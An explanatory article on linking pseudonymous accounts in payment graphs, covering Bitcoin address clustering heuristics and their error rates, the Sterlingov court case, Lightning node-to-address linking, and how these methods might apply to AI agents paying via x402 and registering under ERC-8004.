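# Linking Pseudonyms from Payment Graphs: Bitcoin, the Lightning Network and AI Agents in Marketplaces

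## Pseudonyms, payment channels and how AI agents pay

A payment graph is a network in which each account is a point and each payment is a line from the payer's account to the recipient's. Banks and card companies keep their payment graphs private, but anyone can download every transaction on the ledger of Bitcoin, a digital currency that began running in 2009. The ledger identifies accounts by pseudonyms, which do not by themselves reveal who controls the accounts.

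Researchers and commercial analysts have spent more than a decade working out when two of these pseudonyms probably belong to the same party. They began with Bitcoin addresses and moved on to the Lightning Network, a faster payment system built on Bitcoin. Their methods may now also apply to accounts held by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision. These agents can hold wallets and buy services over the web, and x402, the most widely deployed protocol for such purchases, records them on public blockchains. A customer cheated by an agent has its wallet address and would want to identify the person behind it.

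### Bitcoin addresses and transactions

A Bitcoin address is a string of characters with coins attached and a condition for spending them. Usually the condition is a digital signature that only the holder of one secret key can make. Some addresses require signatures from two keys, which matters for Lightning. Owning coins means only holding the key, because there is no register of owners. A wallet, the software that keeps the keys, can create new addresses for free and without telling anyone, so one person may use thousands.

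A transaction takes coins from one or more addresses, its inputs, and assigns them to others, its outputs. Suppose Ana has 3 coins at one address and 4 at another, and owes a shop 6. Her wallet lists both addresses as inputs, signs for each, and creates an output of 6 coins for the shop. Because a transaction spends its inputs in full, the wallet also creates a second output, called change, which returns the remaining coin (less a fee) to a fresh address of Ana's. The ledger now shows four addresses, the amounts and the time, but not that three of the addresses are Ana's. An observer might still guess that one party signed for both inputs, an inference known as co-spending.

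This is why Bitcoin is pseudonymous and not anonymous. Ana's payment leaves a permanent trail connecting it to other payments, which an anonymous payment would not, and a single outside fact can link her name to that trail. If the shop posted her a parcel, it knows who paid, and it can look up where her two inputs came from and watch where her change goes next. Others can also analyse the trail later, using methods that nobody had thought of when she paid. Romiti, Victor and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Layer Deanonymization Methods in the Lightning Protocol*, used a copy of the ledger with about 567 million transactions and 703 million addresses. They regard the idea that Bitcoin's pseudonyms give anonymity as "largely refuted".

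### A Lightning channel from funding to closing

Bitcoin transactions are slow and cost money. *SoK* (Kolachala, Ababneh and Vishwanathan, 2024), a survey of payment channel networks, puts the average cost of a transaction at about $4.61 in June 2024, whatever the amount sent, which makes payments of a few cents impractical. A payment channel addresses this by letting two parties lock funds on the blockchain once, then pay each other as often as they like without recording each payment there.

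In the survey's example, Alice and Celia each put 50 coins into an address that requires both their signatures. This funding transaction gives the channel a capacity of 100 coins. When Alice pays Celia 20 coins, the two sign a new agreement that gives Alice 30 and Celia 70, and keep it on their own computers. The capacity and the blockchain don't change. Each new agreement cancels the one before. If Alice publishes an old agreement that gave her more coins, Celia has a set period to contest it with proof that both had revoked it.

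When either party wants to stop, the closing transaction records the last agreed division on the blockchain and pays each party its share at an ordinary Bitcoin address. (Romiti and colleagues call this the settlement transaction, but the x402 literature uses "settlement" for something else.) The blockchain therefore shows only the opening and closing of the channel, not the payments made in between or how many there were.

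Users also leave traces before a channel opens and after it closes. Romiti and colleagues describe a typical life cycle in which a user funds a Lightning wallet from an ordinary Bitcoin wallet, then, after closing the channel, either moves the coins out or uses them to open another. All of these are ordinary Bitcoin transactions and can be inspected in the same way as Ana's.

Channels become a network when people pay through one another. Alice has no channel with Hector, but she has one with Celia, who has one with Michael, and so on along a path of several nodes. Each intermediary passes the payment along and can charge a fee. The sender needs a map to find a path, and most of what outsiders can see is public for this reason. Nodes announce a public key, which serves as their pseudonym, and often a nickname and an internet address. They also announce channels, each with its two nodes and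 a pointer to its funding transaction, from which anyone can read the capacity. Researchers call this map the channel graph. Romiti and colleagues used standard Lightning software to copy it every 30 minutes from May 2019, and by September 2020 they had recorded 98,431 channels between 10,910 nodes.

The map shows neither individual payments nor how a channel's capacity is divided between its two ends at any moment. Two parties can also choose not to announce their channel, although its funding transaction is still recorded on the blockchain.

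Lightning protects payments in transit with onion routing. The sender encrypts the instructions for the path in layers, one for each node, and each node can remove only its own layer, which reveals where to send the payment next. An intermediary therefore learns which neighbour the payment came from and which it goes to next, but cannot tell from the message whether either is the original sender or the final recipient.

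An observer can match an announced Lightning channel to the Bitcoin transaction that funded it. According to Romiti and colleagues, Lightning software in 2020 allowed only one of the two parties to fund a channel. The observer can see which Bitcoin address supplied the money and which two nodes share the channel, but the transaction doesn't show which node the address belongs to.

### An x402 payment

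The web's status code 402, "Payment Required", has existed for decades, but hardly anyone used it. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, built the x402 protocol around it and has since handed the protocol to a foundation. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that this body was operating with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon Web Services. Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) counted x402 as one of at least two standards competing to carry payments between machines.

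Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast from a service that charges for each request. According to Coinbase's documentation, the agent asks for the forecast, and the server replies that payment is required, giving the price, the payment address and the accepted forms of payment. The server usually accepts USDC, a stablecoin (a token designed to stay worth one US dollar), on the Solana blockchain or on Base, a network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum.

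The agent's wallet then signs an authorisation, which on Base is a short message. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists its six fields: the payer's address, the recipient's address, the amount, the earliest and latest times at which the authorisation is valid, and a number that can be used only once. In the paper's example, the amount is a tenth of a cent and the authorisation expires 106 seconds after it becomes valid. The agent attaches the message to a second request for the forecast instead of sending it to the blockchain.

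The server then passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a third-party service that checks it against the price. If the authorisation is valid, the server prepares the forecast and asks the facilitator to complete the payment. The facilitator submits the signed message to the blockchain, the token's program moves the money, and the server delivers the forecast. This relies on a token standard proposed in *ERC-3009* (Kim, Britz and Knott, 2020), which lets one party sign a transfer and another pay the network's fee. An agent's wallet therefore needs only the stablecoin it spends.

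The public record of one such payment, or settlement, contains three addresses. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain how to read them on Base in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* The payer's address signed the authorisation, and the recipient's address received the money. The submitter's address, which the blockchain lists as the sender of the transaction, belongs to the facilitator. They found that just 129 addresses had submitted the more than 136 million settlements they counted on Base, so anyone who mistook the sender for the payer would conclude that a handful of companies were buying everything.

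The on-chain record does not identify the operator, the person or organisation in control. Ling and colleagues define the operator separately from all three roles because one operator may control many paying and receiving wallets at once, and "nothing on-chain marks who controls a payment". The record also does not show what the money bought, because the web request stays between the agent and the server. Nor does it show that an AI agent was involved, since any program that can sign can pay.

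x402 usually records each purchase on the blockchain with its payer, recipient, amount and time, whereas Lightning keeps individual payments off the blockchain. An agent that makes five hundred small x402 purchases in a day from one wallet would therefore usually leave five hundred public entries. Coinbase's documentation also describes an option to defer settlement and complete payments in batches.

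The seller may know very little about the buyer. Cloudflare's documentation page *x402* presents it as an advantage that clients pay "without accounts, sessions, or API keys", so the wallet address may be all the seller has, apart from what the web connection reveals. The buyer may know just as little about the seller, and has more to lose. With a payment card, a bank knows the customer and can reverse a charge after a dispute. An x402 payment is effectively irreversible once it settles, as Wang and colleagues point out, and the protocol has no equivalent of a chargeback. A buyer who pays for a forecast that never arrives cannot ask a bank to reverse the payment.

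### A public register of agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, meant to give agents an identity that strangers can look up. It has been live on Ethereum since January 29, 2026. In *What is ERC-8004?*, Singh (2026) reported in September that its identity and feedback registries were running on more than twenty networks. A planned third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet part of the official deployment, and the standard was still a draft.

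Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe how the identity registry works. Registering an agent creates a token with the next free number, and that number, together with the blockchain and the registry, identifies the agent. Whoever holds the token owns the agent and can sell it or give it away. The token points to a file stored elsewhere, in which the owner describes the agent and lists the web addresses where it can be reached. The registry also records a payment wallet, the address where the agent receives money. This is initially the owner's address. The owner can change it with a signature from the new wallet, and transferring the agent to another owner clears the entry.

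A registered agent has a number, an owner address and a declared wallet, which are publicly linked but are all still pseudonyms. The wallet's signature proves that somebody holds its key, but registration does not check who that is. The agent may also spend from a different wallet. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* does not cover payments, and it states that the registry cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are not malicious.

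The registry bars owners from leaving feedback on their own agents, but it only compares addresses, so it can't recognise an owner who uses a different one. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, argues the opposite problem: by publicly linking an agent's number, wallet and other identifiers, the registry can merge activities that an owner meant to keep separate into one traceable profile. Both criticisms are fair, because the registry reveals a good deal about honest owners who use one address for everything but very little about those who take the trouble to use several.

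### Linking and attribution

Imagine a marketplace where agents sell services to other agents. Buyers report that one agent takes payment and delivers nothing. It disappears, and a week later an agent with a new number, owner address and wallet does the same thing. The marketplace might try to establish several different facts.

It could ask whether the same party controls both wallets. Inferring common control is called linking, and the resulting group of pseudonyms is called a cluster. The evidence, all from within one system, is who funded the wallets, where their earnings go and when they are active. Linking relies on heuristics, which are rules that are usually but not always right about common control. For example, Ling and colleagues insist that a common funding source never proves single control by itself, because companies that hold wallets for many unrelated customers also fund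 them from one account.

The marketplace could also try to link the cluster to pseudonyms in another system, such as wallets on a different blockchain, but this requires a trace that connects both systems. Romiti and colleagues, for example, used funding and closing transactions to try to match clusters of Bitcoin addresses to the Lightning nodes under the same control. A successful match may reveal useful details, such as a node's nickname or internet address. They describe this as attributing information to the Bitcoin addresses, but a nickname is only another pseudonym, and an internet address may identify only a hosting company.

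The marketplace probably wants attribution most, which connects a pseudonym or a cluster to a named or responsible party. The graph is seldom enough for this, so somebody has to supply a fact from outside it, as the shop did with Ana's parcel. Other examples are an exchange's customer file or an address that a business has published as its own. Even when the name is correct, the party that controls the keys may not be the one that decided to cheat, because an exchange or a wallet company can hold keys for its users. With agents, the person who gave the instructions, the developer who wrote the software and the company that holds the wallet may all be different. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, lists limited accountability among the field's unsolved problems.

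Linking pseudonyms is useful even without attribution. A marketplace that trusts its clusters can bar an owner's second agent for what the first one did, or ignore praise that an owner has posted through a spare address. Linking alone does not let it recover the buyers' money or take anyone to court. It can also expose people who have cheated nobody. Romiti and colleagues note that a link between a Lightning node and its Bitcoin addresses could reveal an operator's business to competitors. An agent marketplace may want a responsible party, but graph methods mostly supply clusters and links between them. The evidence from Bitcoin, Lightning and the first agent payments has to show how often these lead to a responsible party, and how much the methods harm everyone else in the graph.

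## Grouping Bitcoin addresses by how they are spent

Suppose a Bitcoin transaction spends coins from two addresses, a1 and a2, and a later transaction spends from a2 and a3. Co-spending suggests that one party controls both addresses in each pair. Since a2 is in both pairs, an analyst puts all three addresses in one cluster, even though a1 and a3 have never appeared together.

Software can apply this co-spending rule, also called the multi-input heuristic, to the whole ledger. It starts with every address in its own cluster, merges two clusters whenever a transaction spends from both, and never splits them again. The rule depends on transactions having several inputs, so it can't link the stablecoin wallets that AI agents use, which each pay from a single account.

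In *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues (2013) applied co-spending, a method from earlier papers, to a ledger that then held about 12 million addresses, which produced some 5.6 million clusters. They added a new rule for finding change and a way to name clusters. To name them, they made 344 transactions with exchanges, wallet services, gambling sites and shops, and noted which addresses the other side used. One named address was then enough to name its whole cluster.

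Co-spending misses any address that is never spent together with another. It also splits large businesses that keep their funds in separate sets of addresses. The team found 20 clusters that all belonged to the exchange Mt. Gox.

### Guessing which output is change

Change detection fills some of these gaps. If an analyst can tell which output of Ana's payment to the shop was her change, the address that received it joins her cluster, along with any addresses it is later spent with. If the analyst picks the wrong output, the shop's address joins Ana's cluster instead.

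Wallets of the time usually created a new address for change and never used it again. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore labelled an output as change if it was the only one in its transaction sent to an address that had never appeared before. They skipped transactions that minted new coins or returned change to one of the paying addresses.

This produced over 4 million change addresses. The team had no list of correct answers, so they looked for labels that later events contradicted: an address that received coins again was probably not one-time change. By that test 13 percent of the labels were wrong. Many of the apparent errors came from dice games, which pay winnings back to the address that placed the bet, and the rate fell to 1 percent once the team made allowance for them. Waiting a week before labelling an address brought it down to 0.17 percent. (This is a generous test, because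 a wrongly labelled address that nobody uses again passes it.)

Even with these precautions, the result included a "super-cluster" of 1.6 million addresses that combined Mt. Gox, the payment company BitPay, the wallet service Instawallet and the drug market Silk Road. Some wallets occasionally used a change address twice, which made the customer's next payment look like change. The team excluded the patterns responsible and removed a handful of other errors by hand. They ended with about 3.4 million clusters. Using the 1,070 addresses they had tagged themselves, they could name 2,197 of these clusters, which covered 1.8 million addresses.

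An error rate of 0.17 percent can do this much damage because one wrong label can merge two whole clusters. If one cluster has *m* addresses and the other has *n*, the merge creates *m* × *n* false pairs. For two exchanges with 100,000 addresses each, one mislabeled withdrawal creates ten billion pairs of addresses wrongly treated as under common control.

Busy services are also the most likely to be wrongly merged. Suppose software misreads each payment with probability *p*, independently of the others. After *k* payments between two clusters, the chance that it has wrongly joined them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 0.1 percent, that chance is 63 percent after a thousand payments and over 99 percent after five thousand. Large exchanges reach five thousand quickly because their customers constantly send coins between them.

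### Testing the rules on known change

For years researchers had almost no data for checking change rules. Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, knew of one earlier test, from 2015, which used 37,585 wallets whose addresses had leaked through a weakness in a wallet program. They found a much larger set of known change addresses in the ledger. Suppose a user spends from addresses A and B, and the change goes to C. If the user later spends from C and A together, co-spending puts C in the same cluster as A and B, which reveals that C was the change in the first transaction.

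They looked for such cases among transactions with exactly two outputs, which made up about three quarters of all transactions by June 2021, and found 53 million candidates. They then discarded the doubtful and trivial ones. The largest discarded group, 15 million transactions, came mostly from services such as gambling sites that reused the same few change addresses, which made the change easy to identify without a rule. After all the removals, 35.26 million transactions with known change remained.

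They tested 26 rules on these. Nine are based on the transaction itself. In Ana's payment, for instance, the one-coin output is smaller than either of her inputs, which were 3 and 4 coins. It is probably the change, because either input alone would have covered a one-coin price. The other 17 rules are based on what happens to each output afterwards. Wallet programs tend to build transactions in consistent ways, such as using the same format, so if only one output is later spent in a transaction that matches the payer's pattern, that output is probably the change. The table gives results for five of the rules.

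| Rule for picking the change | Picks the change | Picks the payment by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The less round amount is change (loosest version) | 46.7% | 1.2% |
| Change is smaller than every input | 30.6% | 2.6% |
| Change has the same address type as the inputs | 23.7% | 3.1% |
| Later spend uses the same time-lock setting | 30.7% | 0.3% |
| Later spend has the same number of outputs | 28.3% | 12.9% |

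The middle column shows the true positive rate and the last column shows the false positive rate. In the remaining transactions a rule gives no answer, which is harmless. Most rules have true positive rates between 10 and 30 percent, and they get better or worse as wallet software changes. For example, rounded amounts became a weaker clue over the years, while wallets' habits became easier to recognise as transaction formats grew more varied.

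Combining the rules helps a lot. Möser and Narayanan first had the rules vote, accepting an output as change only if it won by a wide margin. Voting found about 39 percent of change outputs at a false positive rate of 0.06 percent. They then trained a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees, on the rules' votes and on facts about each transaction such as its date and fee. The forest found 82 percent at the same false positive rate.

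Those figures probably overstate how well the method works on strangers' payments. The test answers come from co-spending, so any error in co-spending carries over to them. They also come from users who reused addresses or merged their coins, which careful users did not do. Of the test transactions, 39 percent had three or more inputs, compared with under 8 percent of the transactions whose change was unknown. The model did nearly as well on 11,196 ransomware payments and 268,774 payments between known services, but clustering had helped to identify both of those sets too.

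### What happened to the clusters

Möser and Narayanan then ran the model on about 310 million transactions whose change output was unknown. They accepted an output as change only when the model's estimated probability was at least 99 percent. In testing, this threshold gave a false positive rate of 0.044 percent. If that rate held, over 130,000 labels would still be wrong.

Co-spending alone had already produced one suspicious cluster of about 13 million addresses around Mt. Gox. Adding the new labels merged other clusters into it, so that it held 223.9 million addresses and 113 of the 273 services whose names the researchers knew. The 2013 rule did even worse when applied without its inventors' manual corrections, producing a cluster with 298.4 million addresses and 177 of the named services.

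Möser and Narayanan rescued the method by also using the model's predictions about which outputs are payments. When the model predicts with high confidence that one output is change, it often predicts with equally high confidence that the other is a payment, which is evidence that the payer and recipient are different parties. They therefore prevented the software from merging a payer's cluster with the cluster of anyone the model confidently identified as a recipient. This blocked 413,608 merges, and the Mt. Gox cluster grew by only 10 percent. In seven cases, two named services still ended up in the same cluster.

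Loosening the threshold brought the problem back even with these constraints. There were 12 such cases at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and 60 at 1 percent. Most of the single rules in the table have error rates above 1 percent, so an analyst who clusters the whole ledger with one of them should expect some clusters to combine addresses from unrelated owners.

At least nine in ten of the successful merges involved a small cluster that had made at most one outgoing transaction. These were stray addresses that co-spending had failed to link to their owners' other addresses. Merging them raised recorded payments from 15 darknet markets to exchanges by 13.8 percent, from about 824,000 to 937,000 bitcoins. It also lowered an estimate of how many bitcoins change hands each day by about 12 percent, because more of the apparent payments turned out to be people paying themselves.

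### Where co-spending goes wrong

Strangers can spend together in one transaction without revealing their secret keys to each other, because each person can sign for their own input. Meiklejohn and colleagues thought they would have to share their keys, and for that reason called grouping addresses by co-spending "quite safe". CoinJoin transactions are deliberately shared in this way. *Exploring Unconfirmed Transactions for Effective Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes CoinJoin as a way to combine payments from several spenders so that outsiders struggle to tell who paid whom. If ten strangers take part, grouping by co-spending treats them as one person and merges any clusters they already had.

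Analysts usually try to filter out CoinJoins before clustering. Möser and Narayanan used a heuristic filter, and they warn that CoinJoin and PayJoin, a related technique, can still cause some errors. They also checked 25 random addresses from each of their 100 largest co-spending clusters against the labels on WalletExplorer, a public website. Only one cluster contained addresses with two different service names. This result is reassuring about large services but is weaker evidence about private individuals, whose addresses are seldom labelled.

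An exchange that holds coins for a million customers signs for all of them, so it is correct to put all its addresses in one cluster. But Meiklejohn and colleagues define the controller of an address as the party expected to make transactions from it, who may not own the money. If stolen coins enter an exchange's cluster, the analyst has found the company that took the deposit but can't see which customer made it. Trades between two customers of the same exchange may never reach the ledger.

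Keys can also change hands. Meiklejohn and colleagues give the example of physical bitcoins, metal coins sold with a secret key inside. The manufacturer knows the key, the buyer learns it, and if the buyer redeems the coin at an exchange, the exchange learns it too. They treat the owner as whoever would be expected to spend from the address now. Ordinary clustering doesn't account for when control changes. If the old and new holders each spend from the address together with their other addresses, the software permanently merges the two holders into one cluster. The same applies when someone sells a wallet by handing over its keys.

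### Commercial clusters in court

Address clustering is "widely employed by law enforcement", according to *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026). Police forces mostly rely on companies that sell ready-made clusters with names attached. These companies combine co-spending with their own rules and data, which outsiders can rarely inspect, so published tests on Bitcoin's public record don't establish how well their products work.

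*Ghost Clusters* (2025) tested the best-known of them, Chainalysis, on three illicit services. The researchers interviewed front-line investigators about how they trace coins, then checked the parts of the company's data that matter for this work, namely the addresses, the flows of money and the roles that addresses played. Accuracy ranged from 24.54 to 94.85 percent, while false positives stayed below 0.5 percent. Coverage also changed over time. The study calls the clusters a reliable lower bound. An investigator who finds an address in one has good reason to believe it belongs there, but the absence of an address is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

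The leading American case on this evidence is *United States v. Sterlingov*. Prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed customers' coins to hide where they came from, and of laundering $400 million through it. They used Reactor, Chainalysis's software, to assign over 900,000 addresses to Bitcoin Fog and to trace coins between it, Sterlingov and several darknet markets. The defence called the software "junk science". Fortune (2024) reported that its expert, who worked for a rival, CipherTrace, argued that Chainalysis's attributions were "unverifiable" and that no standards body oversees such companies.

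Federal judges must decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Under the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, they consider whether the method has been tested and peer-reviewed, what its error rate is, and whether specialists accept it. Judge Randolph Moss admitted the blockchain analysis evidence in an order dated February 29, 2024, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *When blockchain analytics meet the Daubert test*. Money Laundering News discussed his reasoning in *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024).

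As evidence that Reactor had been tested, the judge cited an FBI analyst's manual tracing and a competitor's software, which had given similar but not identical results. Undercover payments to Bitcoin Fog had also appeared where expected. Reactor had not been peer reviewed, but academics had studied and approved its co-spending rule. As evidence of acceptance, the judge cited its wide use by government agencies and banks.

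The weak point was the error rate, which Chainalysis had not compiled. The judge relied on the absence of known false positives and on testimony that the software was cautious and tended to leave addresses out. The government also cited a cooperating defendant, who had reviewed a set of clustered addresses and found 99.9146 percent of them correct. *Ghost Clusters* later found a similar pattern of few false positives and many omissions, so the judge's conclusion looks sound, though his reasoning was weaker. The software's caution is a reason to expect few errors, but it doesn't show how many there were, and the defendant reviewed only one set of addresses. The FBI analyst said that exchanges' answers to subpoenas confirmed Reactor's attributions daily, but those answers test how well it recognises exchanges that cooperate with the police, and a secret mixing service doesn't cooperate.

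The three heuristics in Chainalysis's Reactor did not all have the same support. The first is co-spending, the second covers patterns of behaviour particular to each service, and the third is outside information such as leaked data and court records. FinIntegrity reports that the cluster for Sheep Market, a darknet market in the case, rested entirely on co-spending, so anyone with a copy of the ledger could rebuild it. The behavioural rules are harder to check because the government wanted their details kept confidential. According to an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy, those details included what would make Chainalysis leave an address out, which people could use to avoid detection. That is a fair worry, but confidentiality prevents outside researchers from testing the rules that have been tested least.

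A jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024, and he received a sentence of 12 years and six months, according to the IRS's *Bitcoin Fog operator sentenced for money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction in September 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the court found the forensic evidence linking him to the service sufficiently reliable.

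### How sure an analyst needs to be

Neither ruling means that a cluster alone is enough to convict someone. To admit expert evidence, a judge need only find that the method is more likely than not reliable, a standard MagLaw's *AI Takes the Stand* describes as a preponderance of the evidence. Conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the jury weighs all the evidence together. In Sterlingov's case, that evidence included internet records, forum posts and material found in his possession, which provided much of the link between him and the clusters.

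Other uses require less certainty. A researcher estimating total flows can tolerate thousands of small mistakes, as long as no giant cluster forms. An investigator looking for a lead needs only enough confidence to justify the next inquiry, such as asking an exchange who owns an account. The answer may show that the lead was wrong, but the customer whose records the exchange handed over is still harmed. In an American civil suit, such as one brought by a customer trying to recover money, the claimant generally has to show that common control is more likely than not.

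Accusing someone because of one address requires evidence about that address, since an average doesn't show which addresses are wrong. If the cooperating defendant's figure applied to all 900,000 Bitcoin Fog addresses, about 770 of them would be wrong. The accused would want to see the transactions that joined the address to the cluster, and to know whether any of them was a CoinJoin and who held the key at the time.

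## Linking Lightning nodes to Bitcoin addresses

An announced channel's funding transaction shows which Bitcoin address supplied the money, but not which of the two nodes owns that address. The closing transaction can also pay both parties at ordinary Bitcoin addresses without showing which node owns which address.

Romiti and colleagues resolved many of these cases by comparing channels. A single channel leaves two nodes that could belong to the wallet's owner. But if one wallet funds several channels, its owner's node should appear in all of them, while the node at the other end changes.

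The team traced 98,431 channels, opened between January 2018 and September 2020, to 98,240 funding transactions, a few of which opened more than one channel, and 60,447 closing transactions. They filtered out CoinJoins and grouped the addresses by co-spending, which left 138,457 clusters that had funded a channel or received coins from one. Co-spending achieved little, since the 170,777 funding addresses still formed 96,838 clusters.

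### Payments before and after a channel

Lightning software in 2020 usually had a built-in Bitcoin wallet. Romiti and colleagues used the payments into and out of these wallets to merge clusters that had not been linked by co-spending. They looked one payment back from each cluster that had funded a channel and one payment forward from each cluster that had received coins when a channel closed, and found four patterns.

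In the star pattern, one outside wallet tops up several funding clusters. For example, Alice might send coins from her main wallet to her Lightning wallet three times, each time to a new address, and open a channel from each address. In the snake pattern, the change from opening one channel funds the next, and so on. The collector pattern is a star in reverse, with coins from several closed channels ending up in one outside wallet. In the proxy pattern, the owner first gathers the coins from several closed channels in one cluster, then sends them to the outside wallet.

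An exchange that pays many customers would look just like the centre of a star. The team therefore used Chainalysis's labels to discard any group of connected clusters that contained a known service, and accepted a group only if it had a single source or a single destination. Services that Chainalysis has not labelled can still cause errors, as can people who hand a whole wallet to somebody else.

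The snake covered far more clusters than any other pattern, with 18,512, or 19 percent of those on the funding side. Stars covered only 139. On the closing side, collectors covered 3,923 clusters and proxies 3,229. The snake depends on recognising change, which is error-prone in ordinary Bitcoin payments but easier when a transaction funds a channel. The channel announcement identifies the output that goes into the channel, so if there is only one other output, it is probably the change.

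### Nodes with similar names

People who run several Lightning nodes often give them similar names. LNBIG.com, which listed its nodes on its website, used names such as "LNBIG.com [lnd-25]" and "LNBIG.com [lnd-34]". Romiti and colleagues treated two names as similar if the longest run of characters the names had in common was at least 46% of the length of the longer name.

Grouping nodes by similar names alone would produce false matches. For example, WilderLightning and GopherLightning share most of their letters but have different owners. The researchers therefore kept a cluster of similar names only if all its nodes were on the same autonomous system, a part of the internet run by one network operator. Separately, they grouped nodes that had at some time announced the same internet address, or the same address on Tor, a network that hides a computer's location.

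Grouping nodes by name produced 126 clusters containing 363 nodes. Grouping them by shared addresses covered 1,135 nodes, including some of the same ones. Combining the two methods gave 301 clusters containing 1,251 nodes. There is little evidence that these clusters are correct. One operator confirmed a cluster when the researchers asked. The researchers also had LNBIG.com's own list, but they had used it to choose the 0.46 threshold, so it wasn't an independent check.

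Hosting companies are a likely source of error. The nodes in the two largest clusters, of 88 and 65 nodes, have names that follow a template. A single owner might name nodes that way, but so might a company that sets up nodes for its customers. Romiti and colleagues acknowledge that specialised hosting services could cause such errors.

### Working out which end paid

The first of their two linking rules, coin reuse, follows money out of one channel and into another. In their example, Alice opens a channel with Bob using coins from one of her clusters. When the channel closes, her share returns to the same cluster and Bob's share goes to a different one. Alice then uses her cluster to open a channel with a third node. Alice's node is the only one in both channels, so the rule links the cluster to her node. The closing transaction paid only two clusters, so the rule links the other one to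 Bob's node.

The rule requires the same cluster to fund the first channel, receive coins when it closes and fund the second. Only 22 clusters in the dataset did this. Romiti and colleagues kept the requirement because a looser rule could link a cluster to the wrong node. Suppose someone runs a node at home and also has a Lightning wallet on a phone that uses the app provider's node. They open a channel from the home node to Bob's node, close it, have the coins sent to the phone's wallet, and use them to open a channel from the provider's node to Bob's. Bob's node is the only one in both channels, so a looser rule would wrongly link the phone's wallet to it. The strict rule makes no link, because the phone's wallet did not fund the first channel.

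Another condition covers nodes that change their public key. If Dave opens a channel to Alice, closes it, adopts a new key and opens another to her from the same wallet, Alice's node seems to be the only one common to both channels, although Dave funded both. The rule therefore requires the other nodes in the two channels to have been active at the same time, which an old key and its replacement would not be.

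Linking a node identified one side of its other channel closings, which revealed the node on the other side by elimination. After seven rounds of this, the number of linked clusters had grown from 22 to 9,042, and the number of linked nodes had reached 2,170. Most of these links therefore depend on earlier ones, so one wrong link near the start could have caused many more.

Elimination works only if a closing pays two clusters, and most closings do not. *An Empirical Analysis of Privacy in the Lightning Network* (Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues, 2020) found that 69 percent of closed channels had paid everything to a single address, because one party held all the coins at closing. Romiti and colleagues also ignored closings in which one party had punished the other for publishing an old agreement, and closings that paid more than two clusters, which usually meant that the parties had not closed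 the channel cooperatively.

Their second rule, entity reuse, links a cluster of Bitcoin addresses (an "entity") to a node if the cluster has funded several channels and only that node takes part in all of them. For example, if Alice funds channels with Bob, Carol and Dave from one wallet, hers is the only node in all three. The rule doesn't need a channel to close, but at least two of the partners must again have been active at the same time.

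Every link from this rule met that condition, and the rule agreed with coin reuse wherever both gave an answer. Romiti and colleagues conclude that the results contain no false positives, but this conclusion is too strong. The condition rules out only one kind of error, the change of key. Suppose someone runs two nodes from one Bitcoin wallet and opens a channel from each to the same popular node. The popular node is the only one in both channels and the owner's two nodes are active at the same time, so the rule wrongly links the owner's wallet to the popular node. The agreement between the rules is also weak evidence, because coin reuse is, as the researchers describe it, a stricter version of entity reuse.

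### How many nodes and addresses the rules linked

The table shows each rule by itself and then combined with the four payment patterns and the clusters of nodes.

| Method | Addresses linked | Clusters linked | Nodes linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin reuse | 18.16% | 6.53% | 19.89% |
| Coin reuse with all groupings | 20.96% | 8.14% | 23.64% |
| Entity reuse | 19.19% | 7.15% | 22.84% |
| Entity reuse with all groupings | 29.61% | 12.72% | 45.97% |

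Romiti and colleagues report 2,170 linked nodes for both rules, but that number matches only the percentage for coin reuse. They also give a different figure elsewhere, 26.48 percent, for the nodes in the second row. This is probably correct, because it equals 23.64 percent plus the 2.84 percent that they say the node clusters added.

The paper's main result, in the last row, links 45.97 percent of nodes to 29.61 percent of addresses. It comes from entity reuse with all the groupings, not from adding the two rules together. The address percentage is a share of the roughly 238,000 addresses that had funded a Lightning channel or received coins from one. The result therefore covers roughly 5,000 nodes and 70,000 addresses, about 0.01 percent of the 703 million addresses on the ledger.

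Much of the headline figure depends on the snake pattern, which by itself raised the share of nodes linked by entity reuse from 22.84 to 39.84 percent. If the snake pattern often merges the wrong clusters, that figure is too high. Another 3.81 percentage points come from 416 nodes that have no direct link to any Bitcoin cluster but are in the same name or hosting cluster as a linked node. The researchers accept that this evidence is weaker.

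These links let Romiti and colleagues attach node names or internet addresses to 50,456 Bitcoin addresses, or 21.19 percent of those in the dataset. Anyone can do this with public data. The links also show how much of the network one party controls. Five parties with 36 nodes in total held about a third of the capacity. A party's share of the network affects what it can learn about other people's payments.

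Finding the owner's legal name would usually take another step. Chainalysis could link few of the outside wallets that supplied coins to a known service, but most of the services it identified were exchanges, which may know who their customers are. When owners moved coins out of Lightning, the known services that received them were mostly mixers, which are designed to make coins hard to trace.

Kappos and colleagues developed a similar method at the same time and applied it to 174,378 public channels. They followed change from one channel opening to the next, and coins from closings into new openings, then looked for a node that all the linked channels had in common. They identified which party had opened the channel for 89 percent of the public channels, and who owned the output for 77 percent of the outputs from closings. These percentages are much higher than 45.97 percent partly because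 they count channels instead of nodes, so a node with 500 channels counts 500 times.

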